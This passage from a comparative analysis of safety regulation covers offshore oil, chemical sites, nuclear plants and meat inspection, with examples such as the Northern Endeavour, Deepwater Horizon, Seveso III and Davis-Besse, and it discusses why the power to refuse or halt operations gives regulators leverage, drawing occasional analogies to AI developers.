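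On 1 July 2019 NOPSEMA learned that an object had fallen from the corroded structure with enough force to kill someone. Nine days later an inspector banned further production. NOPSEMA's *OHS Prohibition Notice* attributes the ban to the vessel's "current degraded state", in which a structural failure could release oil or gas and cause a fatal fire. To have the ban lifted, the contractor could remove the oil and gas from the deck equipment, survey every structure whose failure might kill someone, and repair any defect whose risk was not as low as reasonably practicable. A general direction to the titleholder followed on 18 July.

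To impose the ban, the inspector had needed reasonable grounds to believe that there was an immediate threat. To have it lifted, the contractor had to satisfy NOPSEMA that it had removed the threat. This shift in the burden of proof was good for safety, but NOGA could not afford it. The group had lost money for four years, and its only income came from the oil that it could no longer produce. It borrowed more in August. In mid-September inspectors found considerable progress, but a restart was at least six weeks away. On 18 September NOPSEMA decided to keep both orders in force, and two days later the NOGA group went into voluntary administration, a form of insolvency. It entered liquidation the following February.

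The halt was not unusually long. NOPSEMA's *Northern Endeavour* (2019), a briefing from the day before the collapse, mentions that the agency had kept the Ichthys gas project from starting production for 74 days, between 3 August and 16 October 2018. NOGA's halt had lasted 72 days when the group gave up. Inpex, the large Japanese company behind Ichthys, could afford to wait. The briefing also suggests replies for ministers in case NOGA's side asked them to intervene, mainly that an independent regulator was already dealing with the matter.

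The order to stop production made the vessel safer for its crew. When NOGA went into liquidation, NOPSEMA advised the government that the risks to safety and the environment were low because the vessel was not producing, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The future of the Northern Endeavour*. But someone still had to maintain a rusting ship, disconnect it and seal the wells, and the government took over in February 2020. NOPSEMA no longer had a company to instruct. That September it closed one of its directions because the titleholder was in liquidation and the vessel was no longer under the offshore petroleum regime, according to its *Published directions and notices*.

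In May 2021 the cleanup was expected to cost A$250 million (Paul, 2021, *Gov't Stuns Oil Firms with Levy to Decommission Abandoned Timor Sea Field*). By 30 September 2026 the government had spent A$1.5 billion on the first of three phases. Milne (2026), in *Northern Endeavour cleanup cost set to exceed $2b*, also reports that people in the industry fear a final bill above A$2.5 billion and doubt the government's ability to manage the project. One contract grew from A$357 million to A$1.03 billion over 16 amendments. In September 2025, two years later than planned, a tug towed the vessel away for recycling in Denmark. The nine wells still need permanent plugs.

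Other oil companies are paying for the clean-up through a levy. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Offshore petroleum cost recovery levy* sets out a charge of A$0.48 per barrel of oil equivalent, which raised about A$1.16 billion in its first three years. Woodside pays the levy too, but according to Boiling Cold's *Federal Govt regulates poorly and gets $360M Northern Endeavor clean-up bill*, it made A$132 million from the affair while NOGA's creditors lost A$165 million. NOGA's liquidator was still in court against the government in August 2026.

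The prohibition notice was only partly responsible for the bill. The fields were running out, and somebody would have had to plug the wells and remove the ship within a few years. The notice brought that work forward, and the owner had no money to pay for it. Walker found that none of the existing controls covered the liquidation of a titleholder. The agency that handles titles had also believed that the law kept it from examining the sale fully. He recommended that the government be able to demand financial security for clean-up costs, and that former owners stay liable if a later owner fails. Parliament enacted the second recommendation, known as trailing liability, in 2021. A regulator that can stop a dangerous operation therefore also needs some assurance that the operator can pay to make it safe. Otherwise, it may hesitate to use the power against the financially weakest companies, which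 are often the ones that neglect maintenance.

### The United States: a plan nobody approves, and permits that somebody must

The United States has never required an accepted safety case offshore. In October 2010, six months after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the Interior Department issued its Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS) rule. The rule requires every offshore operator to write and follow a programme that covers hazard analysis, changes to equipment, training, emergency planning and other subjects. Many companies already had such programmes voluntarily. A 2013 revision required operators to let any worker stop work that looked immediately dangerous.

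No official has to approve the programme before work begins. The operator hires an accredited outside auditor to check it, normally every three years, and sends the results to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) with a plan for correcting any faults. BSEE can also inspect the programme or order another audit. If the programme is inadequate, BSEE can seek a fine and, in a serious case, begin disqualifying the company as an offshore operator.

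SEMS on its own resembles the AI laws that require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But American oil companies also need a permit from BSEE before they drill a well, and the application describes the well's design and control equipment. Inspectors can order a company to shut in a single piece of equipment or a whole platform, which means stopping the flow of oil and gas through it. The government can also suspend operations that threaten serious, irreparable or immediate harm.

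American officials approve the technical details of each well, but they do not have to accept a general argument that the installation and its management are safe. British officials do roughly the reverse. The American method gives the regulator more frequent chances to refuse permission, but a company with a poor safety programme can still get a permit for a sound well design, because the programme and the design go through separate procedures.

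### The 2010 moratorium in court

After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the government used its power to suspend operations on a large scale. On 28 May 2010 Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet (about 150 metres), which stopped work on 33 rigs. The summary of his department's new report on offshore safety gave the impression that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium. Several of those engineers protested that they had reviewed the technical recommendations but had never agreed to a blanket halt.

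Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supplied the rigs, sued. In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, Judge Martin Feldman of the federal court in New Orleans did not deny that the government could suspend drilling, but he examined its reasons, because American courts can set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary. On 22 June he issued a preliminary injunction against the moratorium. The government had not explained why the moratorium applied from 500 feet when the report discussed the special difficulties of drilling below 1,000 feet, or why a failure on one rig justified stopping 33 others, whatever their equipment or record.

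The appeals court refused on 8 July to put the injunction on hold. Four days later Salazar withdrew the moratorium and issued a new one, to last until 30 November at the latest. He defined the new moratorium by type of drilling equipment instead of water depth and gave much fuller reasons, but it covered largely the same rigs. Feldman later held the department in contempt for getting round his injunction. In 2012 the appeals court reversed that ruling, because the injunction had not forbidden a new order.

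The court's scrutiny improved the government's reasoning but caused some weeks of confusion. A regulator that halts a whole industry after one accident will rarely know at first which other installations share the fault, and the *Hornbeck* ruling suggests that a court may not accept a halt on that basis. France's nuclear authority was in a better position in 2016 because it could identify the suspect steel parts and the five reactors that contained them.

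Hornbeck's victory did not restart drilling. Few companies wanted to resume work that a new order might interrupt, and the end of the second moratorium, on 12 October 2010, changed little at first. Every new well needed a permit under stricter rules, and it was 28 February 2011 before the department approved the first one for the kind of deepwater drilling it had halted. Earlier that month, in a related case, Feldman had ordered the department to decide five delayed applications within 30 days, but he did not require it to approve them.

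## Hazardous chemical sites: the duty to prohibit under Seveso III

EU law on dangerous chemicals obliges national authorities to close a site if the operator's precautions against a major accident are seriously deficient. Unlike the American rules for deepwater wells, it does not require official approval before work starts, though most large European sites need a permit under national law. American chemical plants write safety plans that no official has to approve, so their record gives some idea of how well such plans work on their own.

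On 10 July 1976, a chemical plant near Seveso, north of Milan, released a toxic cloud over the surrounding towns. More than a week passed before the authorities learned that it contained dioxin. The European Community passed its first law on such accidents in 1982. The current version is *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III. As a directive, it binds the member states, which must write its requirements into their own law.

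### What operators must send and prove

Seveso III applies to sites that hold more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance. Sites above a second, higher threshold are "upper-tier" and have more duties. The two thresholds are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, and 50 and 200 tonnes for pure ammonia.

If a site holds several substances with similar hazards, the operator divides each quantity by its threshold and adds up the results. For example, a site with 15 tonnes of chlorine and 100 tonnes of ammonia is below the upper thresholds of 25 and 200 tonnes, but 15/25 + 100/200 = 1.1. The total exceeds 1, so the site is upper-tier. An operator therefore cannot avoid the stricter duties just by keeping each substance below its threshold.

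Before building a site, every operator must notify the authority of the substances, their quantities, the planned activity and anything nearby that could cause an accident or make one worse. The operator must also write a major-accident prevention policy, stating its aims and its managers' responsibilities, and review it at least every five years. National law determines whether the operator must send this policy to anyone.

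The operator of an upper-tier site must also send the authority a safety report. In it, the operator must show that it has identified the possible major accidents, taken the necessary measures against them, designed and maintained the equipment to be reliable, and drawn up an emergency plan. The authority must examine the report and give the operator its conclusions before construction or operation begins, within "a reasonable period" that the directive does not define.

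Unlike British offshore law, the directive does not require the authority to accept the report. Some countries nevertheless include acceptance in their procedures. The Irish Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017) gives inspectors criteria for accepting a report, asking for more information, or rejecting it as so deficient that the operator must write a new one.

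Inspectors must visit upper-tier sites every year and other sites every three years, unless the authority has set different intervals after systematically appraising the hazards. They do not have to wait for a safety report, so an operator cannot delay an inspection by sending its report late. Within four months of an inspection, the authority must tell the operator what to correct. If inspectors find an important breach, they must return within six months.

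The operator must be able to prove at any time that it has taken all necessary measures, so inspectors can ask for evidence of safety and do not have to find faults themselves. In this respect, an operator under Seveso III is in a similar position to a licensee, although the directive does not give it a licence.

### What authorities must prohibit and what they may prohibit

Article 19 of the directive requires member states to prohibit the use of a site, or any part of it, where the operator's measures to prevent or limit major accidents are "seriously deficient". In judging this, they must take into account any serious failure to make the corrections that inspectors have demanded. The article also allows them to prohibit use if the operator has not submitted its notification, safety report or other required information on time.

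The power over missing documents is easy to apply, because the authority only has to show that the deadline has passed. Without this power, an operator could gain time by withholding information that would reveal a danger. The duty to close seriously deficient sites requires a judgment about safety, but once the authority has made it, the directive does not let it keep the site open to save the company money. The US nuclear regulator had no such duty in 2001, when it drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor and then agreed to a later shutdown date.

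The duty leaves officials more freedom than it seems to, because the directive does not define "seriously deficient". An official reluctant to close a plant can call its measures deficient, but not seriously so, and ask for improvements. The duty therefore works best against a company that has ignored written demands, because its failures are already on record.

Operators must be able to appeal against a prohibition to a body designated under national law. The directive does not specify whether the site stays closed during the appeal. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can have models withdrawn from the market. This power resembles Article 19, but the Commission does not have to use it.

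### Permission from national law

France requires an authorisation for the more dangerous of its "classified installations", a category that includes factories, depots and large farms. The prefect, who represents the national government in each department, decides on the application after consulting the public. The applicant must include a study of the accidents that could happen at the site. If the prefect does not reply within the legal period, this counts as a refusal.

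When an inspector reports a breach of an authorisation's conditions, the prefect orders the operator to comply by a deadline, and can suspend the installation if the operator does not. The operator must keep paying its staff during the suspension, which makes suspension more expensive for the company but gives workers less reason to oppose it.

In Germany, an installation that could seriously harm its surroundings needs a permit under the Federal Immission Control Act, the main law on industrial pollution. The authority must grant the permit if the applicant meets every legal requirement. In a full procedure, it normally has seven months to decide once the application is complete. If it takes longer, the applicant still cannot start. For minor changes to an existing plant, the operator only has to notify the authority and may normally go ahead if it hears nothing for a month.

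The same German law contains the Article 19 duty, which requires the authority to prohibit the operation of all or part of an installation for as long as the operator's measures against major accidents are clearly inadequate. A German chemical plant needs a permit to open, and the authority can stop it from operating while it still holds that permit. The EU sets the minimum grounds for closure, and each country decides what permission an operator needs before starting.

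### Britain's COMAH regulations

Britain kept its version of Seveso III after leaving the EU. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015), or COMAH, apply in England, Scotland and Wales, and Northern Ireland has *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (Northern Ireland) 2015* (2015). According to *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), HSE enforces the British rules together with the environment agency for England, Scotland or Wales. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) takes HSE's place at nuclear sites.

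The operator of a new upper-tier site must receive the authority's conclusions on its safety report before it starts construction, and again before it starts operating. This makes COMAH stricter for large new sites than a simple duty to file a plan, because a regulator that does not respond delays the project. But the regulations do not say that the conclusions have to be favourable. If the authority finds the measures seriously deficient, it must issue a prohibition to keep the site closed. For a major change at an existing site, the operator normally only has to send a revised report in advance.

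*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015, Section 23* (2015) copies the duty and the power in Article 19, as *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999* (1999) had done for an earlier directive. The authority serves the operator with a notice stating its reasons and the date the ban takes effect. Only the authority can withdraw the notice, and it must do so in writing.

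The authority can issue this notice because the operator's precautions are seriously deficient or its documents are late, even if nothing suggests that an accident is near. An ordinary workplace prohibition notice, by contrast, depends on an inspector's belief that someone could be seriously hurt. Appeals follow the same rules for both.

A company that wants to keep large quantities of hazardous substances must also get consent under planning law, usually from the local council, which consults HSE about the risk to people nearby. Many COMAH sites also fall under environmental permitting, according to *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) offences*, an Environment Agency policy for England updated in April 2026. The agency prefers to use COMAH after a major accident.

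### How often authorities close sites

Between 2019 and 2022, nine member states prohibited operations at 67 sites because the operators' measures were seriously deficient, according to the European Commission's *On the implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025). That is about 17 sites a year out of roughly 11,000. The other 18 member states reported no prohibitions. Some of the 67 prohibitions may have covered only part of a site, since an EU reporting form reproduced by Lexaris includes sites where the authority has prohibited the use of any part.

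Most member states also reported no prohibitions between 2015 and 2018, according to an earlier European Commission report. Authorities generally preferred warnings and other corrective action, and the Commission said that cooperation with operators usually worked well. Member states recorded 8,207 coercive measures in those four years, but the Netherlands and Romania accounted for 93% of them, probably more because of what each country counts than because of the state of its factories. Some countries' penalties were small, totalling only €25,250 in Slovakia and €6,335 in Latvia.

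The number of closures, like NOPSEMA's acceptance rates, cannot show whether authorities are effective or lenient, because the Commission does not report how many sites inspectors considered deficient but left open. The inspection figures are also unreliable. The 2025 report puts the share of lower-tier sites inspected at least every three years at 86%, up from 65% in the previous period, but the earlier report's figures for that previous period work out at 92%.

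The Commission's database contains 62 major accidents for 2019 to 2022, though some investigations were unfinished. The Commission considers this low rate evidence that the directive significantly helps to prevent accidents. This may well be true, but the number of accidents is not enough to determine how much the directive helps without a comparison with similar sites it does not cover.

### Rouen: closing a chemical plant and reopening part of it

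The American company Lubrizol makes engine oil additives at an upper-tier site in Rouen, in northern France. Early on 26 September 2019, a fire broke out in storage areas there and at a neighbouring warehouse company. It burned more than 9,000 tonnes of chemicals and other goods and sent a long plume of smoke over Normandy. Nobody died, but schools closed and the authorities stopped many farmers from selling their milk and crops.

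The fire had destroyed storage buildings and left the main production units largely intact, so Lubrizol could have resumed some work fairly soon. But the prefect suspended the plant and required Lubrizol to get his permission to restart. In November he also formally ordered the company to correct breaches that inspectors had found.

Lubrizol proposed to reopen only part of the site and resume blending additives, with far smaller quantities of chemicals on the premises. A local advisory council, which included officials, councillors, industry and environmental groups, supported the plan. On 13 December, 78 days after the fire, the prefect authorised the partial restart. Opponents objected that nobody yet knew what had caused the fire. The prefect did not need to know the cause to keep the plant closed, and he allowed the restart on the argument that the reduced operation would be safe whatever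 the cause had been.

The case also shows that a permit can fail to prevent an accident. Lubrizol held an authorisation when the fire started, and earlier in 2019 the prefect's office had approved two changes to its storage without requiring a new environmental assessment. Prior approval still gave the prefect established conditions to enforce and a procedure for reopening the plant in stages.

### American chemical plants: safety plans that nobody has to approve

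In the United States, two federal agencies require chemical plants to write accident prevention plans. Congress ordered both rules in 1990, after several deadly explosions and the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, issued its process safety management rule in 1992. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which protects people and the environment outside the plant, issued its risk management rule in 1996.

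OSHA's rule requires the employer to analyse what could go wrong in each hazardous process, repeat the analysis every five years and audit its own compliance every three. It also covers maintenance, training and changes to equipment. The employer keeps the documents and shows them to OSHA on request. Under the EPA's rule, about 12,000 sites must send the agency a plan that includes a worst-case accident scenario and the site's accident record for the previous five years. The EPA can audit a plan and demand revisions, but the plant can operate without waiting for the agency to approve it. American plants often need air pollution permits, but those mainly concern routine emissions.

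An OSHA inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant. The inspector warns the workers, asks the employer to remove the danger and, if the employer refuses, recommends that the Labor Department seek a court order. A judge can issue a temporary order without hearing the company, but it can last no more than five days. Congress has, however, given federal mine inspectors the power to order people out of a dangerous mine on the spot.

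The EPA has stronger emergency powers. In May 2021 it ordered the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands to stop operating after accidents sprayed oil on nearby homes. The refinery had reopened three months earlier, after standing idle for years. The EPA acted under a section of the Clean Air Act that lets its orders expire after 60 days unless it goes to court, which the government did in July. The owner went bankrupt that month. When a new owner planned to restart the refinery, the EPA told it to obtain a new air permit first, but in 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not allow the agency to require one.

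The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot issue rules or fines, has repeatedly found that companies had the required plans but did not act on what they knew. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. The Board reported in 2007 that in the previous ten years OSHA had carried out only nine planned, comprehensive inspections under its process safety rule in targeted industries, none of them at a refinery.

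The EPA had a similar problem. Its inspector general found in 2009 that the agency had never inspected or audited 296 of the 493 sites it considered high-risk. Both agencies were short of inspectors, and more staff might have helped without any change in the law. But the companies had little reason to press for more staff, because the shortage did not delay them as it would have delayed owners waiting for a permit to open a new plant.

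The American rules also depend on lists of substances. In April 2013 an explosion at a fertiliser store in West, Texas, killed 15 people. The owner had filed a plan with the EPA for its ammonia tanks, but the substance that exploded was ammonium nitrate, which was on neither agency's list. A licensing law might not have closed this gap, because it would also have had to define what it covered. Seveso III lists ammonium nitrate, but the store in West held far less than the threshold for fertiliser.

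The Board went furthest after a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in August 2012. A corroded pipe burst and a cloud of vapour engulfed 19 workers, who all escaped. About 15,000 residents sought medical treatment. Over the previous ten years, Chevron employees had made at least six recommendations for more inspections of such pipes or better materials, which the company had not carried out effectively. The Board criticised a system that required the company to analyse its hazards but did not require the regulator to judge whether the analysis and the resulting safeguards were good enough.

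In December 2013 the Board's staff published a draft report that urged California to require each refinery to have a safety case accepted by the regulator. The Board's chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, supported it and cited insurance figures that put accident losses at American refineries several times higher than in Europe. Regulation may explain some of the gap, but refineries also differ in age, size and design. The other two members of the Board declined to approve the draft in January 2014 because they wanted more evidence that safety cases would work in the United States, where regulators had few people qualified to assess them. The Board adopted a revised version later that year. California's refinery rule, in force since October 2017, requires companies to analyse their hazards more thoroughly and consider safer designs, but they still do not need the regulator to accept the result before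 they operate.

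## Why the power to refuse or stop weighs more than a fine

A slow decision costs the applicant money when a licence is required, but leaves the people nearby at risk when it isn't. A licensing regulator therefore has leverage before it has penalised anyone.

### Who pays for delay and doubt

American meat inspection shows why it matters whether a company can operate while a regulator is still reviewing its safety plan. Since the late 1990s, the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to write a HACCP plan, which identifies where contamination could enter and how the plant will control it. No official has to approve the plan in advance, so plants have operated on plans that nobody had checked. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), a study of rules that make companies plan for safety, reports that the department's two largest inspection offices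 expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

If the law had required approval first, the same queue would have kept those plants closed. Meat companies would have pressed Congress to hire reviewers or repeal the rule, and the backlog could hardly have lasted five years. This pressure gives a licence much of its leverage, but it is also the main drawback, because a slow regulator holds up safe plants along with dangerous ones. Canada required fish processors to get their plans approved in advance, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checked them afterwards. Coglianese and Lazer think the FDA had too few resources to do what Canada did.

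Doubt, like delay, leaves a reactor running or shut, whichever it already was. By late autumn 2001, only Davis-Besse and one other plant had not made the nozzle inspections that the NRC had asked for. The request was not a regulatory requirement, as an NRC official insisted in Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002), so Davis-Besse could keep running until the agency was ready to justify an order. In Japan, doubt about a geological fault was enough to keep Tsuruga 2 shut. An official who doubts an AI developer's published safety framework is in the NRC's position or a worse one, because the official has to find a breach of the law while the model is already in use.

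### Why companies may prefer not to know

A company may have reasons not to learn more about its own hazards. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a company thinks a study of its plant has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would save it $1 million. The study is worth 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000, so the company will pay for it if it costs less than that.

Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a change that helps only the public, and that the regulator will force the company to make at a cost of $2 million. This lowers the study's expected value to the company by $200,000, to −$100,000, even if the study itself is free. The company is then better off not doing the study. A regulator who can only punish companies for ignoring their own findings therefore gives them a reason to investigate less.

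An applicant for a licence cannot skip a required safety study, because it gets no permission without one. It can still do a shallow study or leave out an awkward result, but the regulator can refuse permission because evidence is missing, without knowing what that evidence would show.

Gaps in a safety plan matter less to a company that needs no approval. The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44 of them. At 42, the hazard analysis, on which the rest of the plan depends, was incomplete. The plants reviewed were fewer than 1% of the total and may not have been typical. Three years after the FDA's rule for fish processors took effect, most of their plans still violated it. FDA inspectors came once a year and looked at one product line, and about half the time that line was not running, so they could only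 read the paperwork.

Even so, the plans probably did some good. The department found 10 to 60% less Salmonella in meat after the rule took effect, depending on the product, though Coglianese and Lazer caution that such comparisons do not rule out other causes. Plans that nobody enforces can also work when they save the company money. Massachusetts required companies to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans, and about 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of what they had planned.

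Coglianese and Lazer expect such cases to be less common than those in which planning and safety measures both cost the company more than it gains. In those costlier cases, the government has to enforce both. A developer that delays a profitable AI model for safety reasons faces this situation, since it loses sales and most of the benefit goes to other people.

### The fine and the halt in one inequality

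A company that cares only about money will comply with a safety rule if

*C* < *p* × *F* + *q* × *L* × *D*

*C* is the cost of complying. If the company does not comply, it faces a fine of *F* with probability *p* and a halt of *D* days with probability *q*, losing *L* for each day of the halt.

At Davis-Besse, the NRC's fine of $5.45 million was more than double its previous record, according to ISHN's *NRC seeks $5.45 million fine*. The outage cost about $600 million over roughly 750 days, or $0.8 million a day. On the right-hand side, a company would therefore count $5.45 million if it were certain to be fined and $600 million if it were certain to face such a halt. A 0.9% chance of the halt would weigh about as much as the certain fine, since 0.009 × $600 million = $5.4 million.

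If complying would cost $20 million, the company, facing only the fine, would break the rule even if it was sure to be caught. Adding a 5% chance of the halt raises the expected cost of breaking the rule to $5.45 million + 0.05 × $600 million = $35.45 million, so the company complies.

Even with the $28 million criminal settlement added to the fine, the penalties equal the cost of only about six weeks of the outage. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* reports that the settlement also barred the company from recovering the $28 million from its customers. Without such a condition, a utility that can raise its prices may not bear the full cost of a penalty.

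These figures exaggerate the effect of a halt, because the $600 million includes repairs that the damaged reactor needed under any law. But repairs alone do not explain how long the outage lasted. *Financial Impact of Nuclear Power Plants* (Allen, Simko and Cross, 2009) reports that FirstEnergy first expected the outage to take two to three months and cost $15 million to $30 million, and puts the final cost at $588.9 million. In early 2003, with refuelling complete, the company hoped to restart in April. Nuclear Engineering International reported at the time that the NRC's oversight panel also wanted the company to show that it had dealt with its management problems and safety culture. The NRC did not approve the restart until March 2004.

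A halt also costs more the longer the operator takes to satisfy the regulator, whereas a fine, once set, stays the same whether or not the operator has fixed the problem. The NRC proposed its fine three years after workers found the hole, when the reactor was already running again. Where a law caps penalties, as AI disclosure laws do, *L* rises with the company's revenue while *F* stays the same.

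The inequality assumes that managers calculate. Some misjudge the odds, and a few resent officials so much that they would rather lose money than obey. A fine may not change their behaviour, but an enforced halt stops the dangerous activity whatever they think.

### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator that can order a halt may rarely need to do so. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, a paper delivered in 1989, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued that a regulator with severe powers can mostly rely on persuasion. He and the legal scholar Ian Ayres developed the idea in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, and it became one of the best-known theories of how to enforce safety law.

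Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite pictured a regulator's options as a pyramid. At the base is persuasion, which settles most cases. Above it come a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or suspension of the licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator starts at the base, moves up if the company resists and comes back down when it cooperates. Game theorists call this strategy tit-for-tat. The company cooperates early because it can see where resistance leads, so removing the top makes persuasion less effective.

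Braithwaite also had practical reasons for starting gently. Punishment is expensive, and he warned that a very punitive mines inspectorate would spend more time in court than in mines. Punishment can also alienate managers who would have obeyed the law simply because it is the law.

Braithwaite based part of the theory on a study of 96 Australian regulators. One group, which he called "Benign Big Guns", had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. It included oil and gas regulators that could stop production on a rig at huge cost to its owner. He acknowledged that the data could not show how well these agencies achieved their aims. An agency may rarely use its power because companies fear it, or because the agency is too timid.

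Later research has not settled the matter. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, noted that researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, a summary on his website, lists several later publications as evidence that it works, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime. But *Building Better Compliance*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, points out that nobody routinely collects data on corporate compliance across industries. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, also found relatively few empirical studies of rules that rely on safety plans.

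There is better evidence that companies watch what regulators do. Shimshack and Ward found that differences in enforcement explained a significant part of the variation in industrial plants' pollution discharges. In their account, when a regulator penalises one plant, that plant and others in the same state revise their view of how strict the regulator is. One penalty can therefore raise *p* or *q* for many companies. This supports the idea of a credible threat but does not establish that the threat has to be a halt.

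The pyramid is also demanding for inspectors to use. According to *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (Mascini and Van Wijk, 2009), the theory assumes that inspectors can identify the right approach, use it and control its unwanted effects. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a review of the research, warns that without guidance or training, this much discretion can lead to inconsistency and favouritism. If a company sees a rival receive only a warning for the same fault, it may decide that lobbying costs less than fixing the problem.

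### When companies stop believing in a halt

In the inequality, the chance of a halt does not depend on its cost, but regulators are less willing to order a very expensive halt. The inspector general found that cost influenced the NRC at Davis-Besse and linked this to one of the agency's goals, reducing unnecessary burdens on licensees, according to a passage reproduced in the chairman's reply (NRC, 2003). If an operator puts the chance of a $600 million halt at 0.5%, the expected cost is $3 million, less than the fine.

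It is even harder to order a halt when the public needs what the plant produces, as with EDF's reactors in the autumn of 2016. A regulator can have still less power when the state controls the operator. Konisky and Teodoro (2016) argue that public bodies have more reason than private companies to fight regulation through political channels, and that the usual penalties may influence them less.

An operator can also lower the chance of a halt by controlling what the regulator knows. In its criminal settlement, FirstEnergy admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep Davis-Besse running past the end of 2001. The NRC (2006) said it needs complete information from licensees to regulate safety effectively.

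Courts can weaken the threat as well. When ground beef from a Texas company, Supreme Beef, repeatedly failed Salmonella tests, the Department of Agriculture tried to withdraw its inspectors. This would have closed the plant, which could not legally sell meat without them. Supreme Beef sued, and in 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department's Salmonella limits exceeded its legal authority, because the tests partly measured contamination already on the meat when it arrived. Other processors then had less to fear from failing the same test. A minister who overturns a halt, or dismisses the official who ordered it, can have a similar effect across an industry.

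Some powers are too severe to be a credible threat, even when no court or minister interferes. Braithwaite observed that many agencies' only effective power was to suspend or withdraw a licence. Taking a television station off the air, for example, was politically impossible except after an extraordinary offence. Stations knew this, so the regulator's demand that they cooperate "or else" had little force.

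### Smaller halts that regulators can use

Hold points help because they let officials stop an operator briefly, when it has to ask for permission anyway. At Davis-Besse's $0.8 million a day, an extra week offline would cost about $5.6 million. If the operator sees a 50% chance of that delay, the expected cost is $2.8 million. A two-year shutdown with a probability just under 0.5% has the same expected cost, but officials would find the week's delay much easier to impose, and the operator could end it by answering their questions.

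Regulators can also restrict part of an operation, as with the ban on moving fuel at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and the partial restart at Rouen. A partial restriction costs the operator and its customers less, so the regulator can keep it in place for longer. It is useful only if the safe work can continue without the dangerous work. Closing one storage building may be enough at a chemical site, but a reactor with a weakened pressure vessel has to shut down completely.

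In January 2003 critics petitioned the NRC to revoke FirstEnergy's licence for Davis-Besse, so that the company would have to reapply and prove the plant met every rule. The NRC let FirstEnergy keep the licence, but the restart process already put much of that burden of proof on the company without permanently closing the plant.

In 2010, workers found early-stage cracks in the nozzles of Davis-Besse's replacement reactor head during a planned outage. The reactor was off for several months. The NRC allowed it to restart after repairs, and FirstEnergy agreed to replace the head the following year, according to Electricity Forum's *Cracks repaired at Davis-Besse nuclear*.

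## Whether approving a plan weakens the operator's own responsibility

A licensing regulator gets its leverage from the power to refuse a plan, but critics of licensing worry that approving one weakens the company's own responsibility for safety. The company's engineers may write the plan to satisfy officials and stop improving it once it passes. Managers and the public may then take the approval as proof that the plant is safe. After an accident, the company can tell a court that the government checked its plan. The regulator may also defend a weak plan, because admitting the weakness means admitting that it should have refused.

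### Robens and the choice of "acceptance"

In Britain this argument draws on the work of a committee under Lord Robens, a former head of the National Coal Board, which reviewed workplace safety law from 1970 to 1972. *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing* (Payne, 2018), a lawyer's letter to a Queensland parliamentary committee, reproduces its report. The Robens committee counted nearly 500 sets of detailed rules and thought that so much law led people to see safety as the inspectors' job. It called apathy the greatest single cause of accidents at work, and said the primary responsibility lay with "those who create the risks and those who work with them".

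The committee had some evidence that more rules would not help. Factory inspectors had watched 140 construction sites for six months in 1966 and counted 270 reportable accidents, of which only 50 involved a clear breach of regulations. The evidence that regulation causes apathy was weaker. In 1970 factory inspectors made about 300,000 visits and prosecuted fewer than 3,000 offences, and the average fine under the Factories Act was £40. Employers may have neglected safety because breaking the law cost them almost nothing, rather than because they trusted inspectors to handle it. According to NEBOSH, a British body that awards safety qualifications, the legal scholar Robert Baldwin called the committee's view of rules and enforcement "distorted".

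Robens objected to detailed rules more than to prior permission. His committee wanted a central inspectorate to license the sites with the largest stocks of dangerous substances. The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which followed from its report, lets ministers require a licence or an authority's "consent or approval" for an activity.

In 1979, a government advisory committee on major hazards objected to licensing more directly. According to Cullen's *The Development of Safety Legislation* (1996), the committee believed that strongly interventionist licensing tended to take responsibility away from the operator and discourage innovation. It preferred what it called "supervised self-regulation". Under the chemical site rules that Britain adopted in 1984, the regulator did not formally approve or accept a safety case, but it could demand improvements until it was satisfied with the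 information.

For offshore platforms, Cullen himself recommended formal acceptance. The operator still decides how to run the platform safely and is then legally bound by that decision.

HSE uses "approvals" for permissions, such as those for pesticides, that usually specify working methods or equipment, and "acceptance" for safety cases. A regulator that specifies the method shares responsibility for it, whereas one that accepts a safety case has only judged the operator's choice. Similarly, NOPSEMA's *The safety case in context* (2022) states that "the operator owns the safety case" and always remains responsible for preparing it.

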